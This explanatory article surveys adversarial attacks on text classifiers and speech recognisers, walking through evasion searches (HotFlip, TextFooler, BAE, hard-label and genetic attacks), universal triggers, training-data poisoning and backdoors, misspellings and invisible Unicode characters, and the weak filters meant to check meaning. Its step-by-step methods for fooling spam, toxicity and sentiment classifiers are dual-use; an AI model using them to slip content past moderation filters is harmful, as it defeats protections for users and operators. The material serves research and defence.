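# Adversarial attacks on text and speech-to-text systems: evasion, poisoning and privacy

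## What are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on systems that read text or transcribe speech?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail or leak information by exploiting the fact that it learned its behaviour from data. Models that handle language were early targets. Email providers use these models to catch spam, websites to flag abusive comments, and companies to sort recorded phone calls by topic. In each case, someone may benefit from the model's mistakes.

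*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, provides the field's standard taxonomy. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker controls and knows, and the harm they do. For models that classify or predict, this gives three broad classes.

An **evasion attack** alters the input to a trained model, such as an email, comment or recording, without changing the model or its training data. The alteration is called a *perturbation*. If the attack works, the altered input is an *adversarial example*, which the model gets wrong but a person would judge the same as the original. NIST classes the harm as a loss of integrity, meaning the system keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants.

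A **poisoning attack** corrupts the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This too can damage integrity, and it can damage availability if the model becomes so unreliable that people switch it off. Some poisoning attacks plant a *backdoor*, a rule that makes the model give the attacker's output when a *trigger* appears (a certain word, style or sound) and behave normally otherwise. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and later inputs, because the attacker has to plant the rule and then present the trigger.

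A **privacy attack** uses a model's outputs or internals to learn about its training data, or about text encoded in its internal representations. The simplest version is *membership inference*, deciding whether a given record was in the training data. That can be damaging by itself. For example, if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. NIST also counts model extraction, the theft of a model's weights or design, as a privacy attack. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare much stronger evasion attacks.

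The classes of attack correspond only roughly to the kinds of harm. For instance, some attackers send a trained model inputs that take unusually long to process, which reduces availability without any poisoning.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute anything its owner can. NIST's definition also requires knowledge of the training data and settings, and it includes the *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Few real attackers know this much about a commercial system, but researchers study the white-box case because a defence that withstands it should also withstand attackers who know less.

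In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, so a lot depends on what the outputs contain. If a spam filter returns a probability, an attacker who changes a word and sees the figure fall from 0.98 to 0.91 knows to keep that change and try another. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", the same change appears to have done nothing. An attack that has only these labels to work with is a *hard-label attack* (NIST's term is "decision-based"). The attacker can also avoid most of the queries by building a substitute model, attacking it as a white box, and sending the result to the real target. This relies on *transfer*, which means that an adversarial example made against one model often fools another.

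An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a *targeted* attack needs one particular output. The two are the same for a filter with two classes, but in speech transcription, garbling a transcript is much easier than making it contain a sentence of the attacker's choosing. In work on poisoning, "targeted" usually means that the attack affects a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Researchers mostly report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted output.

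### What a text classifier computes

A neural network works on numbers, so software first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token as a point in a many-dimensional space. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up close together. The classifier uses the embeddings to compute a score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities.

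The *loss* measures how wrong the result is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it is 0.4, the loss is about 0.92. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an untargeted evasion attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

The *gradient* shows which adjustments to try. It gives, for every number in the input, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. One backward pass through the network yields all these rates at once, but only for someone who has the weights. Suppose an attacker is thinking of replacing a token with embedding *e* by another with embedding *e′*. The loss ℓ will change by roughly

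(*e′* − *e*) · ∂ℓ/∂*e*

so the attacker can rank thousands of possible swaps without running the model on each. The estimate is rough. As Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out, it assumes that the loss is close to a straight line near the original text and that all the other tokens stay put. They think neither is true in most cases, yet the search usually finds something that works.

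### Evasion as a search, and why words make it harder

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the original input and *d* for some measure of distance. Evasion is then a constrained search:

find *x′* such that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change allowed. A targeted attack replaces the first condition with *f*(*x′*) = *t*, for a chosen output *t*. With images, *d* might be the largest change to any pixel. With text it might be the number of words changed, usually along with a demand for *meaning preservation*: the altered text has to say the same to a person as the original. Whether published attacks meet that demand is disputed.

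This search works well on images. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness very slightly, follow the gradient in tiny steps, and be confident that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Words can't be changed gradually, because their embeddings are isolated points and a short step along the gradient lands in a gap where there is no word. The attacker therefore has to replace whole words and search through combinations. With ten candidate replacements for each word of a twenty-word sentence, there are more than 10²⁰ versions to choose from.

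An attack that replaces a word with its nearest neighbour in embedding space can reverse the meaning of the text. Roth and colleagues note that ordinary embeddings put "fast" near "slow" and "east" near "west", because opposites appear in the same contexts.

This difference changes what counts as a mistake. An image model is too sensitive if invisible noise changes its answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes the opposite fault in language models, called overstability, which an attacker can also exploit. The paper compares a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 with one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. Only two words differ, but the sentences describe different events, so a model that treats them as equivalent is overstable.

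### From sound to transcript

A *speech recogniser* is a model that turns a recording into a transcript. The recording starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second. Software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames, commonly 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures how much energy each frame has in several dozen frequency bands. These measurements, called acoustic features, are the network's input.

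Three seconds of speech make about 300 frames but perhaps 40 letters, and the recording doesn't mark which frames belong to which letter. Two designs for handling this are most relevant here.

One is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to every letter and to an extra "blank" symbol. Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so the frames *h h – e l l – l o* become "hello" (the blank between the two runs of *l* preserves the double letter). Many frame sequences can produce the same transcript, so the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of their summed probabilities. An attacker can compute this loss for any transcript they want the system to produce, then try to reduce it.

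The other design is the encoder-decoder, used by Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. An encoder converts the features of a stretch of sound into internal vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already written. One wrong word can therefore cause errors in later words. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the desired transcript.

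In both designs the gradient runs back to the individual pressure readings. An attacker can change each reading by a tiny amount, much as with pixels, so attacks on speech can borrow methods from images that attacks on text can't use directly. The output is still words, which matters in a *cascade*, a system in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a second model takes only that transcript as input. A perturbation affects the second model only if it changes the transcript, and the second model then processes a wrong word as if someone had said it.

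The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the *word error rate*, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "please call the doctor today" and the transcript reads "please call a doctor to day", "a" replaces "the", "to" replaces "today", and "day" is an insertion. That is three errors over five spoken words, or 60%. The rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser writes "it's top", there are two errors for one spoken word, or 200%. The rate also doesn't reflect how much an error changes the meaning. Dropping "not" from "I did not sign the form" turns a denial into an admission, but it counts as only one error over six words, or about 17%.

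### From spam filters to reading comprehension

Much of the early work on text concerned spam. A naive Bayes filter, the standard type in the early 2000s, gives each word a weight according to how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the advertisement as it is and add words common in legitimate mail until the total falls below the threshold.

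*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam evasion as a search for the change that gets a message past the filter with the smallest penalty. In the main test, the spammer lost one point for each added word and gained 20 for a delivered message, so up to 20 words were worth adding. Of 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all of them after it. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter still missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best move, which reduced the misses to 93 for added words and 164 for synonyms.

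That recovery assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. For their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they trained two filters on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users and measured how many words a spammer without perfect knowledge of the filter would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

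| What the spammer does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, with no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Sends about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Sends more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The guesses came from comparing public text, such as news articles, with public spam, and the table shows the best source for each filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. For the test messages, Lowd and Meek started from a legitimate message and changed it one word at a time until the filter just barely called it spam. Then they added dictionary words one at a time to see which ones made the filter call it legitimate again. The spammer saw only the filter's verdict on each test message, which makes this an early hard-label attack. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary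 use but was easier to beat with test messages, so accuracy on normal mail was a poor guide to security.

The only remedy they found effective was to retrain the filter often, with attacked messages included. But a filter that keeps retraining also learns from mail the attacker sends. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this weakness against SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They sent messages full of ordinary words, which the victim correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. With control of 1% of the training messages, the attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all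 the other mail combined. A narrower version targeted a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target email's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 emails tested. Vassilev and colleagues mention several large real-world attempts around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter.

Spam filters of this kind mostly count words. Jia and Liang instead attacked neural networks that seemed to understand what they read. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They took a question, altered its names, numbers or adjectives to change its meaning, made up an answer to the altered question, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and Jia and Liang then added the statement to the end of the paragraph. It shared many words with the original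 question but didn't answer it.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Ten-word strings of gibberish, tuned against each model's output probabilities, reduced the average for four of the models to 6.7%. These models all predate today's large language models, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform. The results for human readers are less dated. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but much of that drop arose because the attack kept the worst result from up to five versions of each question, and people occasionally make mistakes on any version. With one added sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2% and the best of the sixteen models scored 56.0%.

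## How does an attacker find a change of wording that flips a text classifier?

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the original paragraph without changing the rest. Most later attacks edit the words or letters of the text itself, and a program has to find edits that work. *TextAttack* (2020), an open-source toolkit of published attacks, builds each attack from four parts: a goal, such as making the classifier output any wrong class; a type of change, such as swapping a word for one of its neighbours in embedding space; constraints, such as changing at most 20% of the words; and a search method, which decides which changes to try and in what order.

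The search method depends mainly on the attacker's access to the classifier. For a black-box attacker, the number of queries also matters, because each one takes time, costs money and slightly raises the risk of detection.

### Following the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built a white-box attack on the estimate from the previous section: the gain in loss from a swap is roughly the new embedding minus the old one, multiplied by the gradient. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. The old word is at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (−1, 0.5), so the loss rises when the first number falls or the second rises. The attacker has two candidates:

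- Candidate A, at (0.2, 0.9), gains (−0.8)(−1) + (0.9)(0.5) = 1.25.
- Candidate B, at (0.9, 0.4), gains (−0.1)(−1) + (0.4)(0.5) = 0.30.

Judged by the loss alone, A looks four times as good as B, but its cosine similarity to the old word is only 0.22, against 0.91 for B. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) An attacker who considers only the loss will therefore pick A, which may be an unrelated word. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.8 for word swaps. Under that rule, the attacker must use B and may need further swaps to change the classifier's answer.

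HotFlip's main target was a classifier that reads letters instead of words. A 200-character text in a 70-symbol alphabet allows 13,800 single-letter changes, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip ranks them all using one forward and one backward pass. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of letter changes, because every later letter shifts by one position.

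A single change is often not enough, so HotFlip combines changes with a beam search. At each step, it keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recalculates the gradient for each, and adds another change. It must recalculate the gradient because each change alters the likely effect of the next.

The classifier sorted items from AG's News, a standard collection of short news texts, into four topics, and misclassified about 8% of unaltered items. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, and it fooled the classifier 98% of the time. The success rate was still above 90% when counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence.

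Swapping whole words was much less successful. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. Each replacement had to have a similar embedding to the original word and be the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" alone. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" in a scathing sentence made the classifier call it positive. Later attacks had much higher success rates because their searches could change more words or use looser synonyms.

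### Working from scores

Many attackers can see a model's class probabilities but not its weights. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack designed for this situation. Its strongest target was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers often train further to make classifiers.

TextFooler first works out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct class falls:

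importance of word *w* = score(text) − score(text without *w*)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.95 for "negative". If the score falls to 0.55 without "dull" and to 0.94 without "film", the importance of "dull" is 0.40 and that of "film" is 0.01. If deleting a word changes the predicted class, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's score to that word's importance. It then removes function words from the list.

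TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in an existing set of word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score. It then sends each remaining version of the sentence to the target classifier. If any of them changes the predicted class, TextFooler keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the correct class's score most and moves on to the next word.

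On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, this attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per review, about 215 of them to rank the words. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. These reviews average 20 words, so the attack needed only 166 queries per review but had to change 16.7% of the words.

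Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the MR sentences correctly.

Two of their other findings limit the threat. Adversarial examples transferred poorly on IMDB. Other models still correctly classified 75% to 90% of the reviews that fooled one model, so an attacker can't rely on preparing the whole attack against a substitute model. TextFooler's success against a fake-news detector also depended on the direction of the attack, which an average success rate hides. It easily made real articles look fake, but had much more difficulty making fake articles look real, which is what a propagandist would want.

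### Letting a language model suggest the words

A synonym list offers the same replacements for a word in every context, so it might suggest "broke" for "poor" in "the restaurant service was poor", an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). *BAE* instead gets candidate replacements from a masked language model, such as BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the words around them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same idea at about the same time. Both papers used the original BERT to attack classifiers made from it.

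A word can fit a gap and still mean the opposite of the word it replaces. For "the food was good", BERT may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad". BAE hides the word, uses BERT to suggest replacements, and removes those that lower a sentence-similarity score too far. Li and colleagues leave the word visible, which keeps the suggestions closer to it, and remove antonyms when the task is judging sentiment. One pass through the attacker's own copy of BERT gives candidates for every position in the text without querying the target.

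BAE can also insert words. In a test on Amazon reviews, a BERT classifier started at 96% accuracy. Replacing words brought it down to 36%, inserting them to 20%, and a mix of the two to 11%. TextFooler, which uses ordinary synonyms, brought it down to 30%, further than BAE's replacements alone. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's suggestions do little to disturb a classifier that was itself built from BERT. Results depend heavily on the set-up. In their experiments, TextFooler left BERT with 32% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 13.6% in TextFooler's original paper.

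### Breeding combinations

TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack all search greedily, settling on one change before considering the next, so a poor early choice can spoil the rest of the search. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had earlier tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions of the text and combines parts of them.

The algorithm starts with 60 copies of the text and swaps one word in each. It scores each copy by the probability that the target model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents. A child takes the word at each position at random from one of its two parents, and then the algorithm swaps one more word. It stops when a copy fools the model or after 20 rounds.

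Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. On IMDB reviews cut to 100 words, they fooled it on 97% of those it had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version of the attack succeeded on 52%. They also tested the attack on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence, which averaged nine words. Success fell to 70%, and the greedy version failed completely.

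Li and colleagues later compared three score-based attacks on BERT:

| Texts and original accuracy | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, 90.9% | Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News, 94.2% | Genetic search | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
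| | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Fake-news articles, 97.8% | Genetic search | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |
| | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |

The genetic results for IMDB and fake news come from only 50 texts each. Still, genetic search used the most queries and did the least damage on all three datasets. One likely reason is that it doesn't rank words by importance, so it uses many queries on words that hardly affect the classifier.

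### Working from the label alone

A hard-label attacker can't rank words this way, because deleting "dull" and deleting "film" both leave the review "negative".

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, got round this by working backwards. They started with a badly altered text that already fooled the model, then repaired as much of it as they could. The percentages here are for BERT on IMDB:

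1. Swap randomly chosen words for synonyms until the label changes, giving up after 30% of the words. On average, the result differs from the original in 20% of its words.
2. Put the original words back, starting with those that do most to restore the meaning, and stop before the label returns to the correct one. This leaves 6% of the words changed.
3. Run a genetic search that keeps only versions with the wrong label and favours those most similar to the original. This leaves 3.1%.

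The attacker now uses the label only to check whether a version still fools the model, and guides the search with their own similarity score. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters used a related method, starting from a message that the filter only just classified as spam.

BERT's accuracy fell from 90% to 1.1% on IMDB and from 94.2% to 5.8% on AG's News, where the attack changed 12.2% of the words. Both results are better than TextFooler's, even though TextFooler uses the classifier's scores. The attack probably needs more queries, however. Maheshwary and colleagues gave no counts, but their settings allow 25 rounds of changes for each altered word and up to 50 synonyms tested in each round, which is as many as 1,250 queries for a single word.

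Most later work on hard-label attacks has tried to use fewer queries. TextHoaxer (2022) estimates a gradient in embedding space from labels alone, but the estimates take many queries. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, 2024) also begins with a randomly altered text and restores as many original words as possible. For each word that still differs, it then finds one "transition" synonym to guide the direction of the search, so it doesn't have to test every synonym. *LBA* (2026) argues that greedy choices still limit these methods, and samples combinations instead.

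*PivotAttack* (2026) searches outward from the original text for the words that keep the label from changing, including words that matter only in combination. It argues that the earlier attacks waste queries because they start far from the original and have to work back toward it.

The accuracy figures for BERT and LSTMs come from older models. BERT dates from 2018 and has about 110 million parameters. In tests on large language models as well as older classifiers, PivotAttack had a higher success rate than earlier hard-label attacks and needed fewer queries. So swapping words still fools at least some large language models, and the attacks are still improving. But these tests compare attacks with each other, and the near-total drops in accuracy seen with BERT don't show how often today's strongest models would fail.

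### One phrase for many inputs

All these attacks start again with each new text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of words, which they called universal triggers, that would cause the same mistake when placed in front of almost any text. A universal trigger exploits something the model learned in ordinary training, whereas a backdoor trigger relies on an attacker having tampered with the training.

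The search adapts HotFlip. To make positive reviews look negative, the attacker puts a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews and calculates the loss for the label "negative". The aim is to find the trigger *t* that gives the lowest average loss over all the texts *x*:

minimise over *t*: average of ℓ(negative, *f*(*t* followed by *x*))

The attacker averages the gradient over the batch and uses it to estimate how putting each vocabulary word at each position of the trigger would change the loss. This time the best word is the one that lowers the loss most, because the attacker is aiming for a particular label. The program replaces the filler with the best words, moves to another batch, and repeats until the trigger stops changing.

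An attacker needs white-box access to some model to find a trigger, but can then use it without making any queries. The attacker can also share it with people who know nothing about machine learning.

A three-word trigger cut an LSTM sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues tested five words, adding one at a time to the start of the second sentence in pairs where that sentence follows from the first. Each word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2%, even on a third model that they hadn't used in the search, so these triggers transferred far better than TextFooler's edited reviews.

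Pairs that really were contradictions were much harder to attack, with average drops of 8 to 19 percentage points. The explanation seems to be that the models had learned to rely on certain words in SNLI as shortcuts. According to Wallace and colleagues, the triggers match known biases in the data, where those words tend to appear with certain labels. Some of the SNLI triggers were negative words, however, and putting one in front of a sentence can change what it claims, so in those cases a changed answer isn't always a mistake.

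Most of the triggers for sentiment were nonsense, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can detect such strings. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that triggers can look natural to people and still work, although how best to balance the two aims remained unresolved.

### Misspellings

An attacker who changes letters instead of words doesn't need to find synonyms. Readers cope well with typos, but many classifiers don't, because of how they turn text into numbers. An older, word-based classifier has a fixed dictionary, often of no more than 50,000 words, and gives every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. If a review says "terrbile", the classifier gets only that embedding, though a person would still read the word as "terrible".

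*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called DeepWordBug. The attack ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score, then misspells the most important ones by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter. It doesn't need to check whether each typo works, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a random typo rarely produces another word in the dictionary. The number of queries therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

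Gao and colleagues changed up to 30 letters per email in the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, which reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%. The same number of typos in random words reduced it to 67.8%. The emails average 190 words, so most of the text was unchanged. With the same limit on AG's News, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%. But those items average only 41 words, so 30 changes can misspell most of an item, which makes this result weaker evidence about subtle attacks than the email result.

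Networks that read individual letters are vulnerable too. They have no unknown words, and DeepWordBug cut their accuracy by less, an average of about 48% of its original value compared with 68% for the LSTM. But they build a word's representation from its letters, so one wrong letter can change that representation a lot. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the word with the nearest representation in their network was "moral".

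Most current models use tokens that are often pieces of words, a compromise between the two designs. A familiar word may be a single token, while its misspelling is split into several fragments that rarely appeared together in the training data. The model may still process some of the meaning correctly, depending on how many similar typos that data contained.

In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tried misspellings on deployed services. Their attack first finds the sentences that most strongly support the current label, then the important words in them. For each word, it considers five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, using a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and substituting a related word. It keeps the change that most lowers the current label's score.

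They tested ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial, on IMDB reviews. The attack succeeded on 65.7% to 100% of the reviews, depending on the classifier, and changed 1.2% to 8.9% of the words. Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers failed every time, while Google's failed on 70.1% of the reviews. The companies said they would fix the problem in their next versions, so these figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

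### Characters that look the same or can't be seen

A careful reader will notice typos. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, looked for changes that nobody could see on a screen. Their attacks use Unicode, the standard that gives a number to every character in the world's writing systems. It had almost 144,000 characters at the time. People see the shapes on the screen, but a tokeniser works from the numbers behind them, and the two can differ in four ways:

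- Some characters are invisible. They can break up a word for the tokeniser without changing how it looks.
- Different characters can look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters that both look like "a".
- Control characters can make text appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
- Deletion characters can hide stored letters from the reader.

When Boucher and colleagues replaced one "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, Google Translate translated the name as the Russian word for "father". A sentence that displayed an account number as 1234 was translated into French with the number 4321, because the digits were stored in reverse. Hidden characters also reduced the toxicity score of an insult from 96.8% to 8.2%.

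The attacker needs only black-box access. TextAttack includes a version of the attack that uses differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm, to choose where to put the characters. Boucher and colleagues tested systems for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and detecting toxic comments, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft and open-source models published by Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four methods. A single hidden change significantly worsened the performance of vulnerable models, and three changes made most of them practically useless.

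These results depend on how a service processes text before passing it to the model. Removing invisible characters is simple in principle, but some languages need them. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which studied only invisible characters, found 24 that can interfere when software converts text into tokens. Criminals were already using invisible characters by 2018, when a security company found phishing emails that got past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by hiding zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses. That year, the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin also discussed how to handle similar characters in blackmail emails.

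## Does the altered text still mean the same?

The success rates in the previous section count changed answers, but they don't show whether people would still judge the altered texts as before. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. If that label changes, some of the answers counted as mistakes are correct. For example, if the attack turns a positive review into a negative one, the classifier is right to call it negative.

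### Four requirements

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, pointed out that attack papers had no shared definition of success. They separated three requirements that earlier work tended to merge: whether the text keeps its meaning, whether it is grammatical, and whether a reader suspects that someone has altered it. A fourth useful requirement is whether the text keeps its correct label, because the label usually but not always follows from the meaning. An altered text can fail any one of these requirements while meeting others.

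| Change | Same meaning? | Same correct label? | Correct English? | Unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" to "terrbile" in a film review | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "surprisingly romantic" to "surprisingly sappy" in a film review | No | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| "can't compare" to "can't compares" in a film review | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "over 100°F" to "over 102°F" in a message sorted by topic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
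| "why" to "wherefore" in a text sorted by period of English | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |

TextFooler actually made the changes to "romantic" and "compare". The temperature example is from Roth and colleagues, and in it a system translated the altered figure into German as 22°C.

The effect of a wrong word also depends on the length of the text. One wrong word can ruin the meaning of a short sentence, but a 200-word review usually contains plenty of other evidence of its writer's opinion. An attack on a long review can therefore damage the meaning in several places without changing the correct label.

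### How attacks check meaning automatically

An attack may consider thousands of candidate texts, far too many for people to read, so it relies on automatic filters.

**Word embeddings.** The simplest filter sets a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one. TextFooler and the genetic attack measure it with "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are further processed to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well these embeddings separate good synonyms from bad replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The filter scored 0.98 against dictionary antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense. These embeddings give each word a single vector, however many senses it has, which is how TextFooler came to replace the "ride"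 that a film offers its audience with "motorbike".

Even opposites can pass the similarity check if the threshold is low. TextFooler requires a similarity of only 0.5, and in one review it replaced "impossible" with "conceivable". Numbers such as 100 and 102 are neither synonyms nor antonyms, so the adjustment isn't designed to separate them.

Synonyms taken from a thesaurus can also have the wrong sense. PWWS, another word-swapping attack, takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but it ignores which sense the original word has. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under another. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 PWWS swaps in news items and found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense. These percentages are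 approximate because software identified the senses, but even a large error would leave many swaps that aren't synonyms in context.

**Sentence encoders.** A sentence encoder turns a whole passage into one embedding, and the attack requires the original and altered passages to have similar embeddings. Chiang and Lee tested this by replacing one to ten words per news item. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The two passages share most of their words, and developers rarely train encoders to tell such passages apart, so a single changed digit would be at least as hard to detect as these replacements.

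TextFooler's version of this filter had a further weakness because it compared each new text with the previous altered version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift a little at every step. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the filter compare each new text with the original and kept the same thresholds. With this change, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

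**Part of speech, perplexity and grammar.** Many attacks allow a swap only if both words are the same part of speech, but "good" and "bad" are both adjectives. Others use *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it))

Low perplexity means that the language model gave the words a high probability. "The food was bad" is about as predictable as "the food was good", so perplexity helps to catch gibberish but not reversed meanings. Grammar checkers miss many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee made an average of 4.37 verbs ungrammatical in each of 1,039 correct news items, but the popular checker LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per item.

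**BERTScore** matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using embeddings that depend on context, and averages the similarities. If nine tokens of a ten-token sentence match perfectly and the tenth pair, "good" and "bad", scores 0.8, the average is 0.98. One reversed word lowers the score less in a longer text.

**Language models as judges.** Newer work asks a language model whether two texts mean the same. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a strict version of the test, in which each text must entail the other:

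Eq(*q*, *q′*) = Entail(*q* ⇒ *q′*) and Entail(*q′* ⇒ *q*)

The temperature example shows why the test must check both directions. A temperature over 102°F is also over 100°F, so a one-way test would accept the change. The reverse doesn't follow, so the two-way test rejects the change.

The judge is the only one of these filters that checks meaning directly, but it is expensive. For attacks that generate thousands of candidates, Sharma and colleagues therefore use cosine similarity during the search and use the judge only to decide which final texts count as successes. Even a judge that is usually right can occasionally accept a sentence with the opposite meaning.

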